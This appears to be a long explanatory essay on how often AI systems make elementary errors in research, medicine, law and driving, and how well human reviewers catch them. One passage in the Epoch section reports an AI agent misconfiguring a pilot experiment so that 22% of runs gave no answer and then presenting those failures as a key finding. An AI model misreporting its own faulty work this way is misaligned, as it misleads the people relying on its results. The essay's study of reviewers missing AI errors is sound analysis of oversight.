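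*GhostCite* (2026) examined 56,381 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found an invalid reference in 604 of them (1.07%). At least one cited work was untraceable in 486 papers, and 133 papers gave the wrong title, authors or venue for a real work. People made mistakes like these before language models existed, so AI may not have caused all of them.

Software does most of the searching, but it raises many false alarms. Of the 2,530 references that the *GhostCite* software flagged, 51% were valid and another 19% pointed to websites and other non-academic sources. Checking them by hand took about a month. That is still little work for a conference, since the software flagged one reference for every 22 papers.

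The software can also miss fabrications. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) repeated an automated check of 50 AI survey papers and found that the first check had extracted no references from 16 of them. Those 16 papers contained nine of the 13 fabricated references. All 13 were in four papers, one of which had seven. Someone who finds one invented reference in a paper therefore has good reason to check the rest of its references.

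arXiv, the online repository where many researchers post papers before peer review, draws a broader conclusion. In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a penalty for authors who clearly haven't checked a language model's output. If there is "incontrovertible evidence" of this, he wrote in a post reproduced by FlowingData (2026), "we can't trust anything in the paper". The authors receive a one-year ban. After that, as Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, explains, a peer-reviewed venue must accept any further paper before they can post it on arXiv. Besides invented references, the evidence can be a comment that the model left in the text, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers, an example given by CERN Courier (2026).

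Dietterich's conclusion is reasonable as a rule about trust, because readers can't see how carefully the authors checked everything else, and an invented reference in the introduction suggests they were careless. Such a reference doesn't make the experiments wrong, though. The high standard of proof is also sensible. About seven in ten of the *GhostCite* flags were false alarms, so automatic bans would punish many honest authors. Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) welcomed the policy but doubted anyone could enforce it at scale. The policy also applies mainly to errors that only a machine would leave behind. A wrong sample size would not count as incontrovertible evidence, since people miscopy numbers too.

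Newer models may invent fewer references. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the unevenness of the latest models is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", though this is one experienced user's impression. Counts of invented references in accepted papers will take longer to show any improvement, because papers come out months after their authors write them.

### Numbers copied from other papers

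Researchers who prepare a meta-analysis or a systematic review (a survey of all the studies on a question) have to extract the same facts from every study. *What level of automation is “good enough”?* tested language models on this work and sorted their errors. In 87.8% of the errors, the model missed a value. In another 10.3%, or 2,296 errors, it gave a wrong value. In one case, it gave the size of a control group as 32 instead of 17. In another, it gave the percentage of male participants in the treatment group as 10%, the figure for the whole study, instead of 5%.

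A wrong value looks like any other number, while a missing value leaves a gap that someone may notice, although a reader might assume that the study never reported it. The 10% is especially hard to catch because it appears in the paper, so a quick search would seem to confirm it.

The size of the damage depends on what the number is for. A meta-analysis usually gives more weight to more precise studies. When a study compares the averages of two groups, with n₁ and n₂ people in them, its weight is

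w = 1 / [σ² × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where σ is the spread of individual results. If both groups have 17 people, the sum in the round brackets is 0.118. If the model records one of them as 32, the sum falls to 0.090, and the study gets 31% more weight than it should.

Swapping two groups does more harm. Suppose five equally weighted studies each find that a drug lowers pain by 2 points. If the model swaps the treatment and control groups in one of them, that study will seem to show that the drug raises pain by 2 points, and the average benefit will fall from 2 points to 1.2.

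GPT-4o, an older model, made errors in 5.2% of the data it extracted, according to *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*. At that rate, a review with 300 extracted values would contain about 16 wrong ones. The study recommends using the model only as a second reviewer alongside a person, which is a much better use of it. If the person also gets 5% wrong, and the two make their mistakes independently, both will be wrong on only about one value in 385. The true figure is probably higher, because a badly laid out table can mislead them both. When only one is wrong, their answers will differ, so checking the disagreements will find those errors.

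A high accuracy score for data extraction may not cover numerical results. Challener and O'Horo (2026), in *Comment on "Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System"*, criticise a trial that reported 100% accuracy for OpenAI's o3. The model read only the first 10,000 characters of each article and filled in seven fields, such as the time, the place and a short summary. None of the fields specifically asked for quantitative data, such as the size of an effect, so the perfect score is no reason to trust the same system with a table of results.

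### Research calculations

Models can do some very demanding research almost without error. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less and has an answer that is easy to verify but hard to guess. Five AI agents each tried every problem once with web search and once without.

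| Model | Solved with web search (of 50) | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web search, Astra cost an average of $2.33 per problem. It failed only one of the fifty problems. Every other model failed that problem too, and its solution depends on a rather loose reading of the question. Because the sample is small, Astra's true success rate on similar problems could plausibly be as low as 89%. Even that would be remarkable, since no single physicist would have the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of these problems.

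Some of the other models' errors had little to do with difficult physics. Many of the problems were altered versions of published ones, a little like the altered riddles that models fail. On one problem, Opus used starting data from a relevant paper instead of the data given in the question. It didn't make this mistake without web search. On another, Gemini and GLM used published formulas for five dimensions when the question was about four. Using the data given in the question takes no expertise, but the wrong choice is hard to notice afterwards because every later step can be correct.

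An early mistake can also spoil everything that follows. GLM got a sign wrong near the start of a set of linked problems, and the error carried through the set. This error is largely why GLM scored lower with web search than without it.

### Running a whole project

Researchers also have to decide what to calculate and what the results mean. To test models on this wider range of work, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave them tasks from its own staff. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

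Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an earlier round in October with 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The score was the share of an employee's requirements that the work met. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain that even the round's best average, 65%, means a failed task, because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision. Someone would still have to find and fix each mistake.

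Most of these failures came on work that people also find hard, rather than on easy items. In the November round, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. One case from October is much closer to a simple blunder. While running a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

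This shows how a wrong setting can produce a false result. If a model would have answered 80% of the questions correctly, but 22% of its runs stopped early for reasons unrelated to difficulty, counting those runs as wrong would lower its score to about 62% (0.78 × 0.80). That score doesn't look suspicious, so a reader would have to examine the individual runs to see that many contained no answer.

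The headline result of the Epoch test somewhat understates the models' abilities. Epoch left out a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Employees are also a demanding comparison. In November, two Claude models reached a contractor's level in analysing a data centre.

The results don't contradict Astra's success in physics. Chandra and colleagues point out that a calculation with a definite answer comes late in research, after someone has chosen a question and worked out how to answer it. In their experience, agents are poor at changing direction when a problem proves too hard, and tend to propose problems about uninteresting details. The researchers did not measure either tendency.

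### When the model is right and the expert is wrong

Chandra and colleagues at first thought Astra had failed several more problems. When they went back to the experts who had supplied those problems, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. Once the experts had corrected these errors, Astra's answer was right in every case.

This will happen more often as models improve. Suppose a model gets 2% of 1,000 problems wrong, and an expert gets 10% wrong, independently of the model. The model alone will be wrong on 18 problems, the expert alone on 98, and both on 2. If they give different answers whenever either is wrong, they will disagree on 118 problems, and the model will be right on 98 of those (83%). With a weaker model that gets 30% wrong, they will disagree on 370 problems, and the model will be right on only 70 (19%). An expert's disagreement is therefore much weaker evidence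 that the model is wrong when the model is more accurate.

Researchers should check both the model's answer and the human's before they call either one a blunder. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* compared models' answers with data that two or more people had extracted. When the human data looked wrong or incomplete, the researchers checked the original publications and corrected it.

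But checking only the disagreements favours the model, because a wrong answer counts as correct if the model and the expert both gave it. In *TheoPhysEval*, two independent mistakes would rarely lead to the same answer, since the answers are hard to guess. The bigger risk is that the mistakes weren't independent, because some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their own problems.

### Which errors are cheap to find

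An error is easy to find if it conflicts with something that software can look up or calculate. Otherwise, someone usually has to go back to the source or redo part of the work to find it.

| Error | How to find it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A reference to a paper that doesn't exist | Search databases, then check the flagged references by hand | Low |
| A placeholder or a model's comment left in the text | Read or search the text | Low |
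| A real reference that doesn't support the claim | Read the cited paper | High |
| A missing value in extracted data | Look for gaps, then return to the study | Low to notice, higher to fix |
| A wrong value, or a right one for the wrong group | Return to the study and read the table | High |
| The wrong starting data or formula | Compare with the question, or repeat the calculation another way | Medium to high |
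| A faulty experiment reported as a finding | Examine the settings and individual runs | High |

Simple arithmetic can make some errors easy to detect. Suppose a study had 34 participants, with 17 in each group, and a model reported 32 in one of them. A program could flag the error because 32 and 17 add up to 49, not 34. But it wouldn't detect that the model had swapped the two groups' results, because the totals would stay the same. Mathematics has an unusually strong check of this kind, since a program can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language.

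The quick checks are also the easiest for authors to run before they submit a paper. As more of them do, invented references should become rarer, and a clean reference list will be weaker evidence that anyone checked the numbers.

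## What do such errors do in medicine, law and driving?

In medicine, law and driving, an error can injure a patient or keep someone in prison, whereas a wrong number in a research paper can mislead other researchers for years but rarely hurts anyone directly. These fields therefore make someone responsible for catching errors. A doctor reads the scan, a lawyer signs the brief, and a driver watches the road. An "easy" question here is one that is easy for someone competent at the job, even if most people couldn't answer it. A neurologist, for example, can easily name the parts of the brain.

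### When the right answer is missing

Language models do very well on medical exams. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the models still do well after a small change to the questions. They replaced the correct option in 100 multiple-choice questions from a standard medical benchmark with "None of the other answers". In one question, the correct option had been "Reassurance". A doctor who would have reassured the patient should notice that this option is missing and pick the new one. A clinician checked the changed questions, and the test used the 68 for which the new option was correct.

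All six models did worse on the changed questions. The table shows three of them.

| Model | Original questions right (of 68) | Changed questions right (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 (93%) | 57 (84%) |
| o3-mini | 65 (96%) | 54 (79%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 55 (81%) | 29 (43%) |

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the only reasoning models in the test, lost the least. The three models not in the table each lost between 18 and 25 questions. Bedi and colleagues take these losses as a sign that the models partly recognise familiar answers instead of working them out, much as models do with altered riddles.

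The changed questions may be harder for people too. "None of the other answers" is right only if every other option is wrong, and a doctor might choose the second-best treatment listed instead. The study included no doctors, so nobody knows how much of the drop is specific to models. The questions also differ from clinical practice, where doctors aren't given a list of options.

These models are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on current ones. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* tested somewhat newer models on 793 questions from Japan's national medical exam, without removing the right answers. The four models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored between 95.6% and 97.2%. Gemini, the best of them, got 98.4% of easy questions right, 97.3% of moderate ones and 93.2% of difficult ones. It failed more often on harder questions, as one would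 expect, but it still got about one easy question in 60 wrong.

### A part of the brain that doesn't exist

A 2024 Google paper introducing Med-Gemini, a family of medical AI models, included an example in which the model reported an "old left basilar ganglia infarct" on a head scan. An infarct is tissue that has died for lack of blood. The "basilar ganglia" does not exist. The name mixes up the basal ganglia, a region that helps control movement, with the basilar artery, which supplies the brainstem. According to The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025), doctors typically treat a stroke in one very differently from a stroke in the other.

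The paper had more than 50 authors, and medical professionals reviewed it before publication, but none of them caught the error. If 50 people each had an independent 10% chance of noticing it, they would all miss it only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). Most of them probably never read that line closely, perhaps because each assumed that someone else had. Bryan Moore, a neurologist who didn't work on the paper, noticed the error and told Google. The company corrected its blog post about the model without disclosing the change. After Moore objected publicly, it restored the original wording and added a note that the model had learned a common mis-transcription from its training data. The paper still contained the error more than a year after publication.

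Google calls it a misspelling that didn't change the meaning of the report. Michael Pencina, chief data scientist at Duke Health, thinks the model more likely made the term up. Either way, a doctor would have to guess which structure the term referred to. The scan was an example in a paper, so the error harmed no patient. The model also found a real abnormality that radiologists had missed.

MedGemma, a later Google model that specialises in reading medical images, made a more worrying error. Judy Gichoya, a radiologist at Emory University, showed it an X-ray of a patient with a rib problem. When she included the patient's age and sex in her question, its diagnosis was correct. When she left out those details and asked only "What do you see in the X-ray?", its answer was that the chest was normal. A reader might question a strange term, but most readers expect to see "normal", so only someone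 who looked at the X-ray itself would find this error.

These single cases don't show how often such errors happen. Gichoya told The Verge that AI-written reports contain so many hallucinations that most radiologists couldn't do their work by correcting them, but this is an expert's impression rather than a count.

Official reports of problems with medical devices are not a much better guide to how often such errors occur. Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, a reprinted Reuters investigation from February 2026, describes a navigation system for sinus surgery. In the roughly three years it was sold without AI, the US Food and Drug Administration received eight unconfirmed reports about it, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. After the maker added a machine-learning algorithm in 2021, the agency received at least 100. The rate rose from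 fewer than three reports a year to more than 20, but surgeons may also have used the system more often or become more willing to report problems. Tom's Hardware cautions that the reports are incomplete and don't establish that AI was the cause.

### Court cases that never happened

Courts have a much better record of AI errors because judges explain their decisions in writing. The first famous case was *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a personal injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief citing seven decisions that didn't exist (Elrod, 2026, in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*). One of these decisions listed a real judge among its authors, and its reference number led to a different case.

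The citations were as easy to check as invented references in research papers, but the lawyers failed to check them even after a warning. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, when the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

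Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI made up. It listed 1,455 decisions on 17 May 2026. By 10 October, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, it listed 2,184, an increase of about five a day. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that most of the decisions involve people who represent themselves. They have nobody else to check their work, and often use AI because they can't get a lawyer.

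Of the 1,492 American decisions in the October list, 587 involved a lawyer. Vaquill counted 4 of these from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from the first nine months or so of 2026. Some of the increase probably comes from judges and opposing lawyers looking harder for false citations. The database can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many briefs lawyers wrote with AI or how many false citations went unnoticed. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 decisions and a payment in 158, with a median of $3,000.

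### Real cases, false contents

Invented cases are becoming a less typical error. Elrod, the chief judge of the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, writes that the errors are now often false quotations or false statements about real cases, and that these are harder to recognise. The brief in *Fletcher* contained 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. For example, the lawyer wrote that an earlier court had reversed a penalty it had upheld, a mistake that any lawyer who read the decision would have seen.

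The same error appears in the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), in which a man who had pleaded guilty to drug charges appealed his prison sentence. A member of his lawyer's staff uploaded documents to CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal publisher Westlaw, to produce a first draft of the brief. The lawyer then worked on the draft for six hours. The judges became suspicious partly because the file the lawyer submitted was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

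The brief cited real authorities, but three of its quotations were made up. The tool also wrote that the court had reversed a longer sentence in an earlier case, *Washington*, when the court had upheld it. In a second case, *Anthony*, the court had reduced a sentence for a reason unrelated to the new appeal. The error about *Washington* happened to help the client, and the lawyer could have caught it by reading two decisions, which would have taken a small part of his six hours.

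The court held that lawyers have an ethical obligation to verify what they submit, whatever tools they use, and must "carefully examine the accuracy of every citation they present to this Court". It didn't accept the lawyer's inexperience with the tool as an excuse and ruled that leaving the AI's work to staff fell short of his duty. It removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. The client, who had done nothing wrong, got a new lawyer but had to wait longer.

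A judge on the Tenth Circuit, another federal appeals court, similarly described checking that cases exist and support the argument as an attorney's "fundamental duty to the court", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors*.

Checking every citation also makes economic sense. If a check costs $50 of a lawyer's time and a false citation costs $3,000, the median payment, checking saves money when more than one citation in 60 is false (50/3,000 ≈ 1.7%). UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which tools made for lawyers gave hallucinated answers 17–33% of the time, though newer versions may do better. The calculation assumes that a court would notice every error, but it also leaves out the harm to the client and to the lawyer's reputation, which may be much larger than the payment.

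In a New Mexico murder appeal, the fabrications concerned the facts rather than the law. The defence lawyer gave ChatGPT a computer-generated trial transcript and other material, expecting "a bulletproof summary". The brief he filed contained invented police testimony and witnesses who didn't exist, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Some of the invented statements seem to have described the gunman's clothes. Anyone with the transcript could have searched it for the witnesses' names. In September 2026, the state's supreme court fined the lawyer $5,000 and held him in contempt. He said he had made an honest mistake. His former client, who is serving a life sentence, has a new lawyer, and the appeal is still pending.

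### Robotaxis and school buses

Learner drivers in the United States know that they must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. Robotaxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, have repeatedly driven past such buses. These errors show that driving software, like language models, can fail at things competent people find easy.

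The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, began investigating Waymo in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars going around a stopped school bus that had its lights flashing and stop arm out (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). Waymo told the regulator that it had corrected the software on all affected vehicles by 17 November, and it filed a recall on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles (Wilson, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, 2026).

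The defect could make a car pass a school bus after first slowing down or stopping, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This suggests that the cars often detected the bus and then wrongly drove on. Passengers would have had little reason to expect the mistake, especially if the car had just stopped correctly. With no driver to correct the car, people outside had to notice the error. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

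The fix didn't fully work. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the software update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said every affected car had the new software.

The update may still have helped. The total number of incidents isn't public, and the period after the update may be much longer than the period before it. If the cars had passed five buses a month for three months before the update and two a month for the next twelve, 24 of the 39 incidents (62%) would have come after the update, even though it had cut the monthly rate by 60%. Waymo says it has received no citations over school buses since March 2026, which could mean that later changes worked. But a violation leads to a citation only if someone records and reports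 it, so some violations may have gone uncited. NHTSA has not yet reached a conclusion.

### How often people make mistakes

People make mistakes in these jobs too, so judging whether AI makes fewer requires an error rate for each. For robotaxis, that means knowing how many stopped school buses they met, and how often human drivers pass such buses on the same streets. For lawyers, it means knowing how many citations they filed with and without AI. There seem to be no published figures for either comparison, or for a comparison of how often doctors and AI models make elementary errors in reports.

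The cases do show that people and AI tend to make different mistakes. Radiologists overlooked the infarct that Med-Gemini found, but a radiologist would be unlikely to place it, as Med-Gemini did, in a part of the brain that doesn't exist. Lawyers misread and misquote cases without AI, but they wouldn't invent seven court decisions by mistake. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, presumably because they are distracted or in a hurry, but they seldom stop for the bus, wait, and then drive on while its lights are still flashing.

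Human and AI errors can also combine. Maulin Shah, chief medical information officer at Providence, an American group of 51 hospitals, told The Verge about a note in which someone had accidentally recorded a positive cancer test as negative. An AI tool read the patient's notes, repeated the error and made decisions based on it.

AI may well make errors less often than people in some of these jobs, as most models did on the simple questions of Humanity's First Exam. A robotaxi could also crash less often than human drivers but pass stopped school buses more often.

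### Why a lower error rate may not be enough

An average can hide which patients the errors affect. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 patients, 800 with simple conditions and 200 with difficult ones.

| | Doctor alone | AI alone | Doctor for simple cases, AI for difficult ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in 800 simple cases | 4 (0.5%) | 16 (2%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Errors in 200 difficult cases | 40 (20%) | 10 (5%) | 10 (5%) |
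| Total errors | 44 | 26 | 14 |

The AI makes 18 fewer errors than the doctor, which is a strong argument for using it. But patients with simple conditions are now four times as likely to suffer an error, and almost any doctor would have treated them correctly. They could reasonably object that the hospital has made their care worse to improve someone else's. The last column strengthens their objection, because dividing the work leaves only 14 errors, the best result, as it was with Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics problems. But someone must recognise the difficult cases in advance, which is hard when a headache may be trivial or the first sign of a stroke.

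The number of errors that reach a patient also depends on how many of them other people catch. If a share e of decisions is wrong and colleagues catch a share d of those errors, the share that gets through is

e × (1 − d)

Suppose doctors make 40 errors in 1,000 decisions and colleagues catch 90% of them because they know what to look for, so four get through. An AI system makes only 20, but colleagues catch 60% because the errors are unfamiliar or the text sounds confident. Eight get through, twice as many as with the doctors, even though the system makes half as many errors. Colleagues would have to catch 80% of the system's errors for it to do no worse than the doctors. Shah worries about this with hospital staff: "I don't trust our humans to review them". Jonathan Chen of Stanford, also quoted by The Verge, blames automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough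 checking, which is stronger when the machine is usually right.

The same software error can also occur in many places at once. A driver who ignores a school bus endangers the children on one route, but a defect in Waymo's software can affect thousands of cars in several cities. A good update can correct every car within days, faster than anyone could retrain thousands of drivers. But the company must first find the cause of the error, and the incidents after the update suggest that Waymo hadn't fully done so.

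Courts and regulators also look at specific failures rather than average performance. The judges in *Farris* asked whether the lawyer had checked his citations, not whether CoCounsel makes fewer mistakes than a tired lawyer. NHTSA is investigating whether Waymo fixed one particular defect, regardless of how often its cars crash compared with others. Both approaches make someone responsible for errors that are easy to prevent, even if the system does well overall.

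Shah thinks AI should have to make far fewer errors than people, partly because he can talk with a doctor who has made a mistake about how to avoid it next time. This is a good reason to want better ways of tracing and correcting AI errors, but it doesn't justify a higher standard in every case, because engineers can sometimes identify the cause of a software error more precisely than a doctor can explain a lapse of attention.

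Chen thinks AI can and should meet a higher standard, but he warns that requiring it to work perfectly without people could mean losing benefits it already offers. An absurd error does a patient no more harm than an ordinary one with the same result. If fewer patients are harmed with the system, after all the checks, and no group is much worse off, rejecting it because its mistakes look foolish would leave more people injured.

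## How well do people catch these errors when they review AI output?

The standard safeguard against foolish AI mistakes is having a person review the output before anyone acts on it. In experiments, reviewers' success depends less on how easy the question is than on how easy the answer is to check and whether they actually check it. It is still reasonable to hope that people will spot easy errors, since anyone can count four mugs but few can check a calculation in theoretical physics.

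### Ordinary people as checkers

Zhou and colleagues tested whether people catch these errors in the second of their two human studies. They showed participants language models' answers to questions of varying difficulty and asked whether each answer was correct, incorrect or a non-answer, with the option to say they were unsure. The dangerous mistake is to accept a wrong answer as correct. If people reviewed easy material well, they would rarely make this mistake on the easiest questions in any task.

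Reviewers accepted wrong answers rarely enough to be safe only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. An anagram can be hard to solve, but a proposed solution is quick to check by comparing the letters. In the other three tasks (geography, science and transforming information), there was almost no level of difficulty at which people reliably caught the errors. Participants could tell which questions were hard, but they didn't reject more of the answers to them. Zhou and colleagues conclude that relying on human oversight of these systems is "a hazard".

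Most of the participants weren't experts, and few people can name the largest city within 98 km of Altea without looking it up. A reviewer with a map would do much better. The study is therefore stronger evidence about people who can't check an answer than about people who can but don't.

### Judging the reasoning by its conclusion

A model's written reasoning might make review easier, because a reader can look for the step that goes wrong. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 online workers one moral scenario each, presented as a picture and a short text. The workers also saw a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, along with its reasoning. In some versions, the researchers had removed a necessary step from the reasoning, added a contradiction or invented a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated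 their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

These detection rates probably overstate how often people notice errors. Some readers reported an error when there was none, so some of the correct reports must have been guesses. If 15.5% of the readers who noticed nothing reported an error anyway, only about 28% noticed the missing step ((0.394 − 0.155) / (1 − 0.155)), and about 63% noticed the contradiction. The question also told participants to look for errors, and ordinary chatbot users don't get that instruction.

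Readers who missed a flaw rated their trust at 3.12 on average, almost the same as readers of sound reasoning, while those who found it rated their trust at 1.99. Agreement with the verdict and trust in the system had a correlation of 0.82, so people seem to have judged the model largely by whether they liked its conclusion. The correlation doesn't show whether agreement or trust came first, and it is more natural to judge an answer by whether you agree with it when the question is moral than when it asks for a count. But something similar could easily happen with a plausible count of mugs.

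### Why careful people miss errors

Automation bias can lead people to follow a machine's output even when they can see the evidence against it. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had 88 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. The students had practised finding the faults themselves, and the researchers had warned them to check every diagnosis. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, 11 students followed it. Six hadn't checked every reading they needed. The other five had, but four of these apparently hadn't taken in what they saw. A log of which files a reviewer opened is therefore poor evidence that the review worked.

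People can also let AI do all the thinking, which Shaw and Nave (2026) call "cognitive surrender" in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Participants in their experiments could consult a chatbot while answering reasoning questions. They got about 46% right without help, 71% when the chatbot was right and 31% when it was wrong, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. In the first study, people who opened the chat followed wrong advice about 80% of the time. They had chosen to ask for help, so the rate might be lower for a reviewer whose job is to doubt the answer.

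Rare errors are harder to catch than common ones. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses experiments in which students sorted pictures of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. Students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells when only 10% of all the cells were cancerous, and a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common. No AI was involved, but a reviewer looking for a few wrong answers among many right ones has a similar task.

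Tiredness needn't be the cause, because the students knew how common the cancerous cells were. When errors are rare, giving a doubtful item the benefit of the doubt is usually correct. Suppose one answer in 200 is wrong, and that 70% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones look odd to a reviewer. Then

P(wrong, given that it looks odd) = 0.005 × 0.7 / (0.005 × 0.7 + 0.995 × 0.05) ≈ 6.6%

A reviewer who accepts every odd-looking answer will be right 93% of the time but will catch no errors. Reviewers have to check about 15 such answers to find one real error, and most people will presumably start to check fewer.

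Fluent wording makes wrong answers look less odd. A person's clear, confident explanation is some evidence of competence, but a language model can write a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one. Shaw, quoted by Wharton Executive Education (2026), notes that AI "speaks with confidence" and "carries few markers of doubt". When Park and colleagues changed only the tone of the reasoning, 50.4% of readers reported an error in the hedged version and 40.5% in the confident one. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) found that evaluators relied more on surface features as tasks became denser, and accepted well-written wrong answers.

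People say time pressure has a similar effect. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless". In the main experiment, 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote programs. Some programs contained a defect that the tests available to participants didn't catch. Participants often missed these defects while feeling highly confident. Many ran general checks that couldn't have exposed the problem, and some found evidence of the defect but misread it.

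### One error in 200 items

Suppose a model produces 10,000 items with one error in every 200, and a reviewer who reads everything catches 70% of the errors. The reviewer catches 35 of the 50 errors and misses 15. For each error caught, the reviewer reads about 286 items (200 / 0.7), which takes nearly five hours at a minute per item.

| Share of errors caught | Items read per error caught | Errors left in 10,000 items |
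|---|---|---|
| 90% | 222 | 5 |
| 70% | 286 | 15 |
| 50% | 400 | 25 |
| 30% | 667 | 35 |

The review cuts the error rate from 0.5% to 0.15%, which may be well worth the effort if an error would do a lot of harm. The earlier rule for when to check is for a reviewer who catches every error. If the reviewer catches only a share d of them, a check is worthwhile only when p × d × L is greater than c, so an error has to be more likely or more harmful to justify checking.

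A second reviewer who also catches 70% of errors would find about 10 of the remaining 15, but would have to read about 950 items for each one. This assumes that the errors the first reviewer missed are no harder for the second to catch, which is optimistic if both find the same answers plausible.

Having several reviewers vote can even make things worse. As Epping and colleagues point out, if each of three reviewers has a probability p of spotting an error, the majority spots it with probability

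p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three reviewers each have an independent chance p of catching an error, a majority of them will catch it 78% of the time when p is 70%, but only 35% of the time when p is 40%. For rare errors it is better to act on a single reviewer's objection, which would catch 78% at p = 40% (1 − 0.6³). However, this also raises more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 2% of 9,950 correct items, one reviewer raises 199 false alarms and three together raise about 585.

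### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included judging its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the advice on three of the six cases contained deliberate errors. About 70% of participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

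In one trial, physicians given error-free AI advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those given advice that was wrong on three cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the wrong advice lowered scores only on those three cases, the loss on them was about 28 points. The trial had no group that worked without AI, so part of this loss may come from not having good advice rather than from being misled.

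Experience helps people catch AI errors, but even very experienced reviewers can miss many. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

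Both studies used far more wrong advice than a good system would give. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). The final diagnosis matched the wrong advice in 93 of the 120, though in 81 of those 93 the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. In the other 12, the pathologist had switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one. Across the whole trial, 477 diagnoses changed from wrong to right with AI assistance, and 32 changed from right to wrong.

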